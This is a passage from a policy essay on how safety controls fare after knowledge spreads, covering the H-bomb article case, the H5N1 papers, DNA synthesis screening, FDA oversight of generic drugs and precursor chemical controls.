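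The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a hobbyist who had followed the case and put together much of the same information as the article. The government then asked the court to lift the injunction because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. As in Bernstein's case, the appeal ended without a decision, so it is still unclear whether the government can use the Act to stop someone who works only from public material from publishing.

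The injunction delayed one article by a little over half a year. It could not contain the information, because it bound only the magazine and the people working with it, while the sources were open to any patient reader. The lawsuit may even have sped things up, since Hansen wrote his letter because of the dispute. (It also told readers that Morland was roughly right, which they could not otherwise have known.)

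Publication also does not seem to have helped anyone build a bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs materials that few countries can make, and the controls on those materials did not depend on what a magazine printed. A dangerous capability can therefore stay scarce after information about it becomes public, as long as some physical input can still be controlled, and biologists had to ask whether their field had such an input.

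### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

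The NSABB reviewed both manuscripts that autumn and asked the journals to publish them without the methodological details that someone could misuse. It wanted the main conclusion made public because until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and health officials needed to know that it could.

This plan required a way to give the full method to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see it, but no such system existed. The board called for one and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without it, redaction would also have kept the details from the people tracking the virus.

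Kawaoka and Fouchier presented further data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and then revised their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned both men and received a classified briefing. It unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

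The board was now judging different manuscripts, so it had not simply changed its mind. The majority thought the new versions would not enable anyone to misuse the work in the near term. They also thought the findings might help countries watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic if the United States appeared to be hiding useful health information. The six dissenters held that Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because the laboratory mutations might not be the ones that arise in nature, and existing surveillance systems could not have spotted a dangerous strain in time anyway.

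The disagreement over the paper's benefits involved some guesswork about the future. But all 18 members had the paper itself when they judged what it would enable, and a third of them still disagreed with the majority. A rule that forbids publishing "enabling" information assumes that experts can recognise it.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get a licence before sending his manuscript to an American journal, because it considered the manuscript subject to the European Union's export controls on dual-use technology. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. His employer challenged the requirement, and a Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

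*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed the details by about half a year but did very little to contain them. By then, the two papers on flu transmission were among the best-known in biology. The dual-use label probably reached far more people than the papers would have on their own.

The dispute's more durable result was a policy on dual-use research of concern, which the US government issued in March 2012. It moved the review from the finished manuscript to the research itself, so that agencies would look for dual-use problems in proposals and continuing projects. This follows from the board's experience that by the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors, their students and the reviewers already know the result, and the only choice left is whether to tell everybody else.

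Later administrations revised these rules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the latest version, released in July 2026, ends federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and expands independent review of other risky studies. Purely computational work remains largely exempt, though a new group of officials will monitor it. Research is thus still reviewed in advance 14 years after the argument over two papers. It is less clear how much risk this review has removed, since the rules work through American grants and a laboratory that doesn't need the money can ignore them.

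### Tiered access to the protein-design data

Thirteen years after the flu papers, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere published a paper in *Science* for which they had built the kind of access system that the NSABB had asked for. They had found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins, and that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous sequences did not reliably recognise them.

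Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team borrowed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds an unknown flaw tells the software's maker first and the public only after a fix is available. The project began in late 2023. For ten months the researchers worked in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and others to test the screening software and write improvements. They published in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the fixes.

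The team still had to decide what to publish. It consulted government agencies and biosecurity groups, which gave conflicting advice. Some wanted everything released so that other scientists could check and extend the work, and others wanted restraint. The team sorted the data and code into tiers by how much harm they could do, with low-risk summaries at the bottom, sensitive technical data in the middle, and the most critical software at the top.

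The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, runs the system. Researchers who want restricted material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants must sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality before they receive anything. The rules also provide for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system indefinitely.

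Journals generally want authors to share the data behind a paper so that readers can check it. *Science* accepted this paper with tiered access to its data. Microsoft believes no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

This is the only one of the four episodes in which somebody clearly used the delay to build something. The suppliers' improved software keeps working whether or not anyone else rediscovers the flaw, as the persistence view predicts. The claim that suppliers adopted the repairs "globally" comes from Microsoft itself. Containment is more doubtful. The tiers restrict access to this team's data and code, but anyone can read the paper's main finding, and another group with similar design tools could repeat much of the work. The system is also voluntary, so a scientist can post everything online without asking IBBIS.

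Others want to extend the model from data to software. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers for AI programs used in biology, with stricter checks on users of programs that have more potential for misuse. NTI had earlier called for the international screening software that IBBIS now provides, so its proposal shows the idea spreading among allies but not yet to sceptics.

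### From papers to DNA orders

The Microsoft paper was about screening because by then many biosecurity specialists no longer expected much from controls on publication. The genetic sequences of many viruses have been public for decades. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook, New York, made poliovirus from its published sequence without starting from any live virus. No journal could withdraw that sequence, but somebody still had to manufacture the DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls the conversion of a digital sequence into physical material the key chokepoint. Screening DNA synthesis resembles controlling the chemicals used to make illegal drugs.

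DNA suppliers began checking orders before any government asked them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to a few suppliers in the early 2000s. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a small piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless by design, but the story embarrassed the industry, and seven companies formed a consortium that summer. The consortium relied on volunteer labour and eventually became inactive.

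The companies also had legal reasons to screen voluntarily. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. It defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared they might accidentally help someone break the law. They also expected more regulation and wanted to shape the next law before Congress wrote it.

In 2009, gene synthesis companies nearly settled on a weaker screening standard. Five German firms had drafted a code that required a human expert to examine every suspicious match. Expert time was expensive and the price of DNA was falling, so two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper check in which a computer alone would compare orders with a preselected list of sequences that the two companies would keep up to date. Critics replied that many firms were already doing better than this,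 and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol was very similar to the German code and kept the expert review. The market leaders thus came round to a standard that their smaller competitors had written, whereas on the persistence view leaders set the standard and others copy it.

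A member of the IGSC checks both the order and the customer:

- Software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with general reference databases.
- An expert reviews any worrying match and then accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or refuses it.
- The company collects the customer's contact details and institution, and compares names with government watch lists.
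- Customers who want sequences from regulated pathogens or toxins must explain the intended use, and the company verifies who they are independently. Since 2017 members have promised to sell such sequences only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.
- The company keeps its records for eight years.

The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, a year after the protocol. It was voluntary, and some in the industry thought it less strict than their existing practices. A 2015 review nevertheless found widespread compliance.

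The IGSC has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. The number of companies may matter more than capacity for an access restriction, since one careless supplier is enough to defeat it. Mehta and Hopkins find that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that the present figure is lower. They also want governments and suppliers to disclose little about which companies screen, so that buyers with bad intentions cannot identify those that don't.

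Screening makes public information harder to use, mostly for people without a laboratory or a credible employer, but it doesn't stop the information from spreading. The harm it prevents is hard to measure because biological attacks are so rare that a decade without one is very little evidence that screening works. Some specialists have argued that practical laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle than access to DNA. If they are right, screening has mattered less than its supporters think, though it will matter more if AI models make that skill easier to acquire.

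### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States has moved from issuing guidance to setting conditions on research funding. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, about a week after the framework's first stage was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

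NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run its orders through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that such software has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. Earlier frameworks relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance, but NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers.

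The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Machines already in use are another gap. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, is concerned that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines. These machines are a harmful installed base, like the web servers that kept export-grade ciphers. The same article quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money to carry it out.

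Closing the gap for private buyers would take an act of Congress. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. The House has its own bill, but neither has become law. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

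The DNA companies have a commercial reason to ask for regulation. Suppliers that screen orders pay for software and experts, but compete on price with suppliers that don't screen. A law requiring screening would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies selling in the United States. It could also protect large firms from smaller competitors that find compliance harder to afford. Mehta and Hopkins consider this a real risk, and suggest that cheap outside screening services and public standards would reduce it.

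Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would go further than the American policy by covering every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union and allowing fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. China and India have no national screening policy. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but as *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out, no country has to adopt it.

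Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could still reach much of the world. Buyers in the United States account for about 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins therefore estimate that a law covering the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. The estimate assumes that suppliers who build a screening system for American customers will use it for their other customers too. Many probably would, since screening every order is simpler than sorting customers by country. BGI and Tsingke, two major Chinese suppliers, already tell the IGSC that they screen. But suppliers with no American customers would have no new reason to start screening.

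## Generic and overseas drug manufacturers after patents expire

A company that develops a new medicine is usually its only seller until the patents expire. Other companies then sell copies, called *generic drugs*, for much less. Generics make up about 90% of the medicines that Americans receive, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, and the US Senate Special Committee on Aging reports that India supplies about half of them.

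Safety rules still apply after these followers enter the market because American law regulates the product, whoever makes it. No company can legally sell a medicine in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether its factory is in New Jersey or Hyderabad. This makes medicines the clearest case of a safety requirement that followers must meet too. The encryption controls, by contrast, left foreign rivals such as Brokat free to sell stronger products.

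### From the first trials to the first copy

Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug approved after 1962 generally had to produce its own evidence that the drug was safe and worked. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 replaced this with a bargain between originators and their followers. The Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The originator puts the drug through several rounds of clinical trials. Estimates of the average cost of bringing a new drug to market run from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.
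2. The originator obtains patents, which usually last 20 years from the date of application, and lists them in an FDA publication known as the Orange Book.
3. A generic company files an abbreviated application. It must certify that the Orange Book lists no patent, that the patent has expired, that it will wait for the patent to expire, or that the patent is invalid or does not cover its product.
4. If the generic company disputes a patent, the patent holder has 45 days to sue. A suit filed in time generally stops the FDA from approving the copy for 30 months, unless the generic company wins in court sooner.
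5. If the case is still undecided after 30 months, the FDA may approve the copy. The company can then start selling, at the risk of losing the case later.

FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)* explains that originators got longer patents to make up for time lost to FDA review, while a successful patent challenger could get 180 days without competition from other generics. The application is "abbreviated" because it generally omits the animal studies and the human trials of safety and effectiveness. The applicant only has to show that its product performs like the original in the body. Congress deliberately shortened the diffusion lag and let followers rely on the leader's safety evidence.

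### The bioequivalence test

Two products are *bioequivalent* if the body absorbs the drug from both at about the same rate and in about the same amount. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual test. Healthy volunteers take the original and the copy in random order, waiting long enough between doses for the first to leave the body. Researchers take 12 to 18 blood samples around each dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The peak of the curve reflects how fast the body absorbs the drug, and the area under the curve reflects how much it absorbs.

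The researchers then estimate the ratio of the copy to the original for each measure. If *d* is the average difference between the logarithms for the copy and the original, the estimated ratio is e^*d*, and the 90% confidence interval runs from e^(*d* − *m*) to e^(*d* + *m*). The margin *m* grows with the variation in people's results and shrinks as more people take part. The copy passes only if the whole interval lies between 80.00% and 125.00%. These limits are symmetric in logarithms, at −0.223 and +0.223, because 1.25 is 1/0.80. A copy whose true ratio was exactly at one of the limits would pass at most 5% of the time.

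Hammami, De Padua and colleagues (2017) bought generics from pharmacies in Riyadh and retested them on 700 volunteers for *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products*. The table shows their peak concentration results for one generic version of metformin, a diabetes drug, and one of omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid.

| | Metformin copy | Omeprazole copy |
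|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the original | 98.45% | 84.85% |
| Logarithm of the ratio (*d*) | −0.016 | −0.164 |
| Margin (*m*) | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Interval in logarithms | −0.072 to 0.041 | −0.235 to −0.093 |
| 90% confidence interval | 93.06% to 104.15% | 79.04% to 91.08% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The omeprazole copy fell below the lower limit by less than one percentage point, and it passed comfortably on total absorption. The study did not show equivalence, which is a weaker finding than showing that the two products differ too much. With four times as many volunteers, the margin of error would have halved, and the same ratio would have passed with an interval of about 82% to 88%.

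The entire interval has to fit inside the limits, and the FDA separately recommends that the drug content of the tested batch be within 5% of the original's. The limits therefore don't allow a tablet to contain 20% less or 25% more of the drug, as people sometimes assume. *Comparing generic and innovator drugs* (2009) reviewed 2,070 studies behind generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007, and found that the generics differed from the originals by an average of only 4.35% in peak concentration and 3.56% in total absorption.

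Those were the studies that won approval, so they cannot show what companies sold later. The Riyadh study is more informative on that point. All 42 generics matched the original on total absorption, and 38 matched it on peak concentration, while the other four just missed. However, two-thirds failed to match the amount absorbed by the time the original reaches its peak, which the standard test does not measure. That could matter for a drug that has to act quickly.

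For some drugs, even a small difference in dose can be dangerous. The FDA recommends a more demanding study for these drugs. Volunteers take both the generic and the brand-name drug twice, so that researchers can compare how much the results vary as well as their averages. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) replaced the agency's 2001 guidance on the calculations.

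### What the copies inherit

The evidence from the originator's trials is the most valuable thing a generic company inherits. It would make little sense to give thousands more patients a placebo to learn what is already known. The evidence stays useful however many companies make the drug, and it still protects patients if the originator stops selling it.

The law also generally requires generic companies to use the same label wording as the original drug, so warnings based on what happened to the original's early patients appear on the generic too. This arrangement works less well for dangers discovered later. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue generic companies under state law for failing to strengthen a warning, because federal law did not let those companies change the label on their own.

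All manufacturers must meet the same manufacturing standards, but generic manufacturers have to work out their own production methods. Fortune's *Are generics really the same as branded drugs* (2013) points out that the originator does not hand over its methods.

George Ball managed factories for medical companies before becoming a business professor. His *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025) distinguishes between a drug's design and its manufacture. Two companies can make the same design, one with trained staff and good ingredients and the other with badly calibrated machines and careless suppliers. Patients, pharmacists and insurers cannot tell the results apart, so they choose on price, which rewards the company that cuts corners. Ball blames the Hatch-Waxman Act for assuming that approved generics need little further checking.

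The criticism is a little unfair to the Act, which has made medicines far cheaper and never exempted any manufacturer from inspection. But it identifies a real difference between the trial evidence that generic manufacturers inherit, which lasts without further effort, and good manufacturing, which lasts only if somebody keeps checking.

### Bribery, heparin and Ranbaxy

The first large failure was in the United States. In 1989 a congressional investigation revealed that generic companies had bribed FDA reviewers to favour their applications. Mylan, a generic company that suspected its rivals were getting better treatment, had hired private detectives and taken their findings to Congress. Investigators also discovered that two firms, Bolar and Vitarine, had cheated on bioequivalence tests by submitting the original drug in place of their own copies.

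Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992, which lets the FDA bar offenders from the drug approval process. A company convicted of a felony connected with a generic application cannot file new ones for at least a year, and an individual convicted of a similar crime can never again work for a drug applicant. Exclusion suits this industry as a penalty because its profits depend on approval.

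In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients had severe allergic reactions to heparin, a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. The American company Baxter had sold much of the affected heparin, using an active ingredient from a plant in Changzhou, China. Somebody in the supply chain had apparently added a cheap chemical that passed for heparin in the standard tests. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths that might have been connected, though some of these patients were already gravely ill. The agency had never inspected the Changzhou facility because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

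Baxter was an established manufacturer of an established drug, not an inexperienced follower. The danger came from a supplier further up the chain, where American buyers had little idea who was doing what. The problem remains, since the Senate committee finds that Indian manufacturers get about 80% of their active ingredients from China. The episode did lead to new laboratory tests that detect the contaminant, which became part of the official American standard for heparin and which every supplier now has to pass.

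Ranbaxy, once among India's largest drug companies, deceived the FDA with false records. Dinesh Thakur, a manager there, learned that the company was inventing test data, resigned, and contacted the FDA in 2005. In 2008 the agency blocked imports of about 30 drugs from two Ranbaxy plants. In May 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and lying to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. Among other things, it admitted giving false dates for tests of how well its drugs kept in storage. An Indian competitor later bought Ranbaxy, which had ceased to exist by 2018 (Counterview, 2025).

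The sanctions were heavy but came very slowly. Eight years passed between Thakur's first contact and the guilty plea, and the case depended on an insider. Meanwhile, in 2011, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's copy of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug and one of the best-selling medicines in history, on the understanding that a plant in New Jersey would make it.

### Comparing Indian and American generics

These scandals show that cheating happens, but they don't show whether it harms many patients. For a long time nobody outside the FDA could study that on a large scale, because the agency treats the location of a drug's factory as confidential. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal* by extracting factory locations from a public database of drug labels.

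The researchers compared generics with the same active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and route into the body. Their sample contained 2,443 drugs, 1,284 from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones. India made 93% of the drugs from emerging economies. Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025) gives the study period as 2009 to 2018. For each drug, they counted reports to the FDA of side effects that led to outcomes such as hospitalisation, disability or death.

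Generic drugs made in India had 54% more reports of serious adverse events than equivalent drugs made in the United States, after adjusting for sales and other factors, according to a press release from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business. Older drugs accounted for the difference. John Gray, one of the researchers, suggests this is because drugs keep getting cheaper as they age, which puts more pressure on manufacturers to cut costs.

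The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug companies, called the study "ill-researched". According to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes 'ill-researched' US study linking Indian generics* (2025), the alliance argued that the FDA's database records suspected links between drugs and side effects without proving them, may contain several reports of one event, and does not record how many people took each drug. Thakur, now a public health activist, replied that manufacturers assess many of the reports for causation before sending them in, and that the FDA relies on the same data when deciding on recalls.

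The missing patient numbers are the weakest of these objections, because the study adjusted for sales. Duplicate reports would matter only if they were more common for Indian drugs. Ball, another of the researchers, argues that flaws in the data should affect drugs from both countries at random. That is plausible but unproven, since companies submit many of the reports and some may be more diligent than others. Hospitals that buy the cheapest version may also treat sicker patients.

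The problem was concentrated in older drugs, which cost-cutting explains better than careless record-keeping does, though other causes are possible. The difference in quality is probably real, but the 54% figure is less certain. That figure is relative, so it doesn't measure how often patients were harmed, and it doesn't describe Indian factories today. Thakur thinks the study covers one of the industry's worst periods, when the FDA was barring dozens of Indian plants from exporting to the United States.

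### Inspecting factories overseas

The FDA can require an inspection of a foreign factory before it lets the factory's products in. Since 2012 the generic industry has paid much of the cost of inspections through user fees, which raised about $300 million in the first year. Foreign plants pay $15,000 a year more than American ones because they cost more to inspect. The law that created the fees also ended a rule that had required inspections of American plants every two years but set no schedule for foreign ones. The FDA now chooses which plants to inspect based on risk, regardless of location.

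FDA inspectors usually arrived at American plants unannounced, while foreign plants got up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The notice was given for practical reasons, such as arranging visas and travel, but 12 weeks is also enough time for a plant to clean up and rewrite its records.

The FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 it had made 94 of these inspections in India and 16 in China, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). Ball and colleagues compared the results for Indian plants with those of earlier, announced inspections at the same plants. The odds of receiving the FDA's worst grade were nearly 250% higher when inspections were unannounced. For a plant with an 11% chance of the worst grade in an announced inspection, that would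 mean a chance of about 30%.

Comparing each plant with itself removes many possible biases, but not all. The earlier inspections took place before the pilot, and the pandemic had interrupted the FDA's foreign visits, so some plants may have got worse in between. The FDA issued 779 written notices of objectionable conditions in 2019, 215 in 2021 and 466 in 2022, according to CIDRAP's *Tainted-drug deaths, weak regulation corrode confidence in Indian drugs*. The low figure for 2021 reflects the interruption and is not evidence of better factories.

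The Indian alliance notes in its defence that the share of inspections of Indian companies ending in the worst grade fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, below a worldwide figure of 14%. Indian plants may well have improved, since regulators from Europe and elsewhere also inspect many of them. But if advance notice hides problems, the true rate was probably higher than reported in both years.

In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants and clarify its rules so that inspectors refuse hotels and taxis from the companies they inspect. It was conducting about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, counting food and other products as well as drugs. Even with advance warning, foreign plants had serious deficiencies more than twice as often as American ones.

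### Countries with weaker regulators

American patients at least have a regulator that can turn a shipment away. In 2022, cough syrups killed children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia. CIDRAP puts the year's total at more than 300. Indian companies made the syrups sold in The Gambia and Uzbekistan, and Indonesian companies made those sold in Indonesia. The syrups contained diethylene glycol or ethylene glycol, toxic industrial chemicals that can contaminate the harmless solvents in syrup or be substituted for them to save money.

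This danger was already known. In 1937, diethylene glycol in a liquid medicine killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. Chemists have known how to test for the poison for decades, but that knowledge could help only where somebody had the equipment and authority to use it, and The Gambia had no laboratory for testing medicines.

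After the deaths abroad, India began in June 2023 to require exporters of cough syrup to have each batch tested at an approved laboratory. It did not require this for syrup sold in India. In the autumn of 2025, at least 20 young children died in central India, most of them in the state of Madhya Pradesh, after taking a syrup called Coldrif. Officials in Tamil Nadu, where a small company made the syrup, found that a sample was 48.6% diethylene glycol, when the legal limit is 0.1%.

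The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2017 that about 10.5% of medicines in low- and middle-income countries were *substandard*, meaning that an authorised product failed its quality standards, or *falsified*, meaning that someone had lied about its identity or origin. The WHO pooled 100 studies covering more than 48,000 samples. Researchers often collect samples where they already suspect a problem, so the true share could be lower, but it would still be far above what a strict regulator would tolerate.

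India's industry serves both kinds of market, though often from different factories. Companies that can pass an FDA inspection have good reason to sell to Americans, who buy in large quantities, while those that can't will sell elsewhere. The American rule may therefore raise standards in the plants that export to the United States but do little for the rest of the industry. A batch that one country rejects can also end up in another that doesn't check, which displaces the risk onto patients in countries that had no say in the rule.

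### Why a rule can work at the point of sale

The FDA has no police powers in India, but it can keep a product out of American pharmacies by refusing approval or stopping a shipment at the border. A company that wants American customers then has to fix the problem. Complying costs little compared with the value of the market, because a bioequivalence study needs a few dozen volunteers, while the originator's trials may have needed thousands.

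Approval rules also work better because customers want drugs that work, which is what the rules require. Few doctors or insurers would choose an unapproved copy over an approved one at a similar price. By contrast, people who downloaded the encryption program PGP wanted the very thing that export controls were meant to keep from them. Buyers of illegal drugs also want what the law prohibits, and the makers of those drugs never apply for approval.

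Customers who want quality put less pressure on manufacturers when they cannot see it. Ball proposes putting the country of manufacture and a quality rating of up to five stars on every drug label, building on a 2022 recommendation from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine. In experiments with thousands of participants, he and his colleagues found that consumers and pharmacists preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star one from the United States or Canada. Choosing between hypothetical labels is easier than paying more at a real pharmacy, but the result suggests that requiring disclosure could give manufacturers a reason to compete on quality. The FDA could start from the risk scores it already uses to decide which plants to inspect.

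The threat to exclude a supplier also becomes less credible when patients depend on that supplier. In late 2022, FDA inspectors at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in India found torn-up records, some of which a worker had allegedly poured acid on. The plant made a large share of America's cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. Halting production there contributed to a national shortage of cancer drugs, Gray said in a lecture reported by the University of Delaware. In 2023 the FDA let hospitals import a Chinese company's version of cisplatin that it had never approved.

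## Controls on drug precursor chemicals

A *precursor* is a chemical that a manufacturer converts into a drug. Most precursors also have lawful uses, for example in medicines or perfumes. Traffickers seldom have the equipment to make precursors from scratch, so they get many of them from lawful producers and traders. Regulators can reach these companies, so governments regulate them in the hope that illegal laboratories will run short of ingredients.

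Methamphetamine, a strong stimulant, looked like a good target for precursor controls. In the early 1990s its makers mostly started from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, the decongestants in many cold remedies. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, explain that making either one requires a complex, large-scale industrial process, while the other ingredients are easy to replace. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by *The Oregonian*. People making methamphetamine at home therefore depended on these factories, through several middlemen.

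The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had already tried this approach on Quaaludes, sedative pills that Americans took in huge numbers around 1980. Colombian traffickers pressed counterfeit pills from methaqualone powder bought from overseas factories. In an interview for Frontline's *The Meth Epidemic*, Gene Haislip, the DEA official in charge, says he traced some of the powder to Hungary and brought photographs and shipping papers to the government there, which agreed within days to stop the exports. He says he did the same with other suppliers, as far away as China, and that the trade in fake Quaaludes never recovered. Haislip is describing his own success, but the drug did disappear. The exporting countries gave up very little, because doctors were abandoning methaqualone and the United States banned it in 1984, whereas millions of people still wanted ephedrine and pseudoephedrine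 for their colds.

### Scheduling and export notices

Article 12 of the 1988 United Nations drug-trafficking convention made precursor control an international duty. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body that monitors the drug treaties, assesses a chemical and recommends whether to control it. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose members are governments, can then vote by a two-thirds majority to add the chemical to one of two tables, a step called *scheduling*. Scheduling takes full effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments. Governments must then monitor trade in the chemical, require companies to document shipments and report suspicious orders, and seize consignments when there is enough evidence that they are bound for illegal laboratories.

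An importing country can also ask for a *pre-export notice*. Before the goods leave, the exporting government names the buyer, the seller, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected time and place of arrival. Officials in the importing country can then check that the buyer exists and has a use for the chemical. Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through an online system run by the INCB. More than 190 countries and territories used it in 2025 to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments, according to UN News (2026), citing the INCB's latest annual report. In March 2025, three tons of a fentanyl precursor were stopped because of a notice, according to the United Nations. The chemical had come under international control only the previous December. But INCB slides from 2025 show that recipients had viewed only 85% of the notices sent since 2006, so roughly one in seven could not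 have prompted a check.

The duties in Article 12 apply only to listed chemicals. For unlisted chemicals, the INCB keeps a surveillance list that only governments can see, presumably because a public list would suggest chemicals to traffickers. It also offers a voluntary version of the notice system, which its *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* describes. A government that wants to stop a shipment of an unlisted chemical has to rely on its own law or on the seller's goodwill.

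### The 1995 seizures

The United States passed its first precursor law in 1988 and spent the next 18 years amending it, because each version left out a form of the chemicals that traffickers could use instead.

| Year | What the law controlled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powder | Tablets and capsules |
| 1993 | Tablets with ephedrine as the only drug | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
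| 1996 | Sales of medicines above 24 grams | Blister packs of any size |
| 2000 | Sales above 9 grams | Blister packs of any size |
| 2004–2006 | Retail sales of cold medicines, including blister packs | Small purchases by many different people |

The first law did not control finished medicines because makers of cold remedies had lobbied against it and Haislip gave way to save the rest of the bill. He later called this a mistake. Police found ephedrine tablets in an illegal laboratory within a month of the law's enactment, according to the DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*. Some suppliers were close to being part of the drug trade. Haislip recalls a Florida business whose customers asked it to leave out the binder that held its tablets together, because the binder made them harder to process.

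Traffickers also bought abroad. In March 1994 a customs officer in Dallas opened a container on a flight from Switzerland and found ephedrine, part of a 3.4-metric-ton shipment bound for Mexico City. Investigators traced more than 70 tons from the Czech Republic that had passed through three Swiss brokers. The Czech Republic and India then tightened their export rules. In the United States, the DEA seized over 25 tons from three companies between May and December 1995. Records showed that one manufacturer had bought about 191 tons in the previous 17 months and turned most of it into tablets for traffickers.

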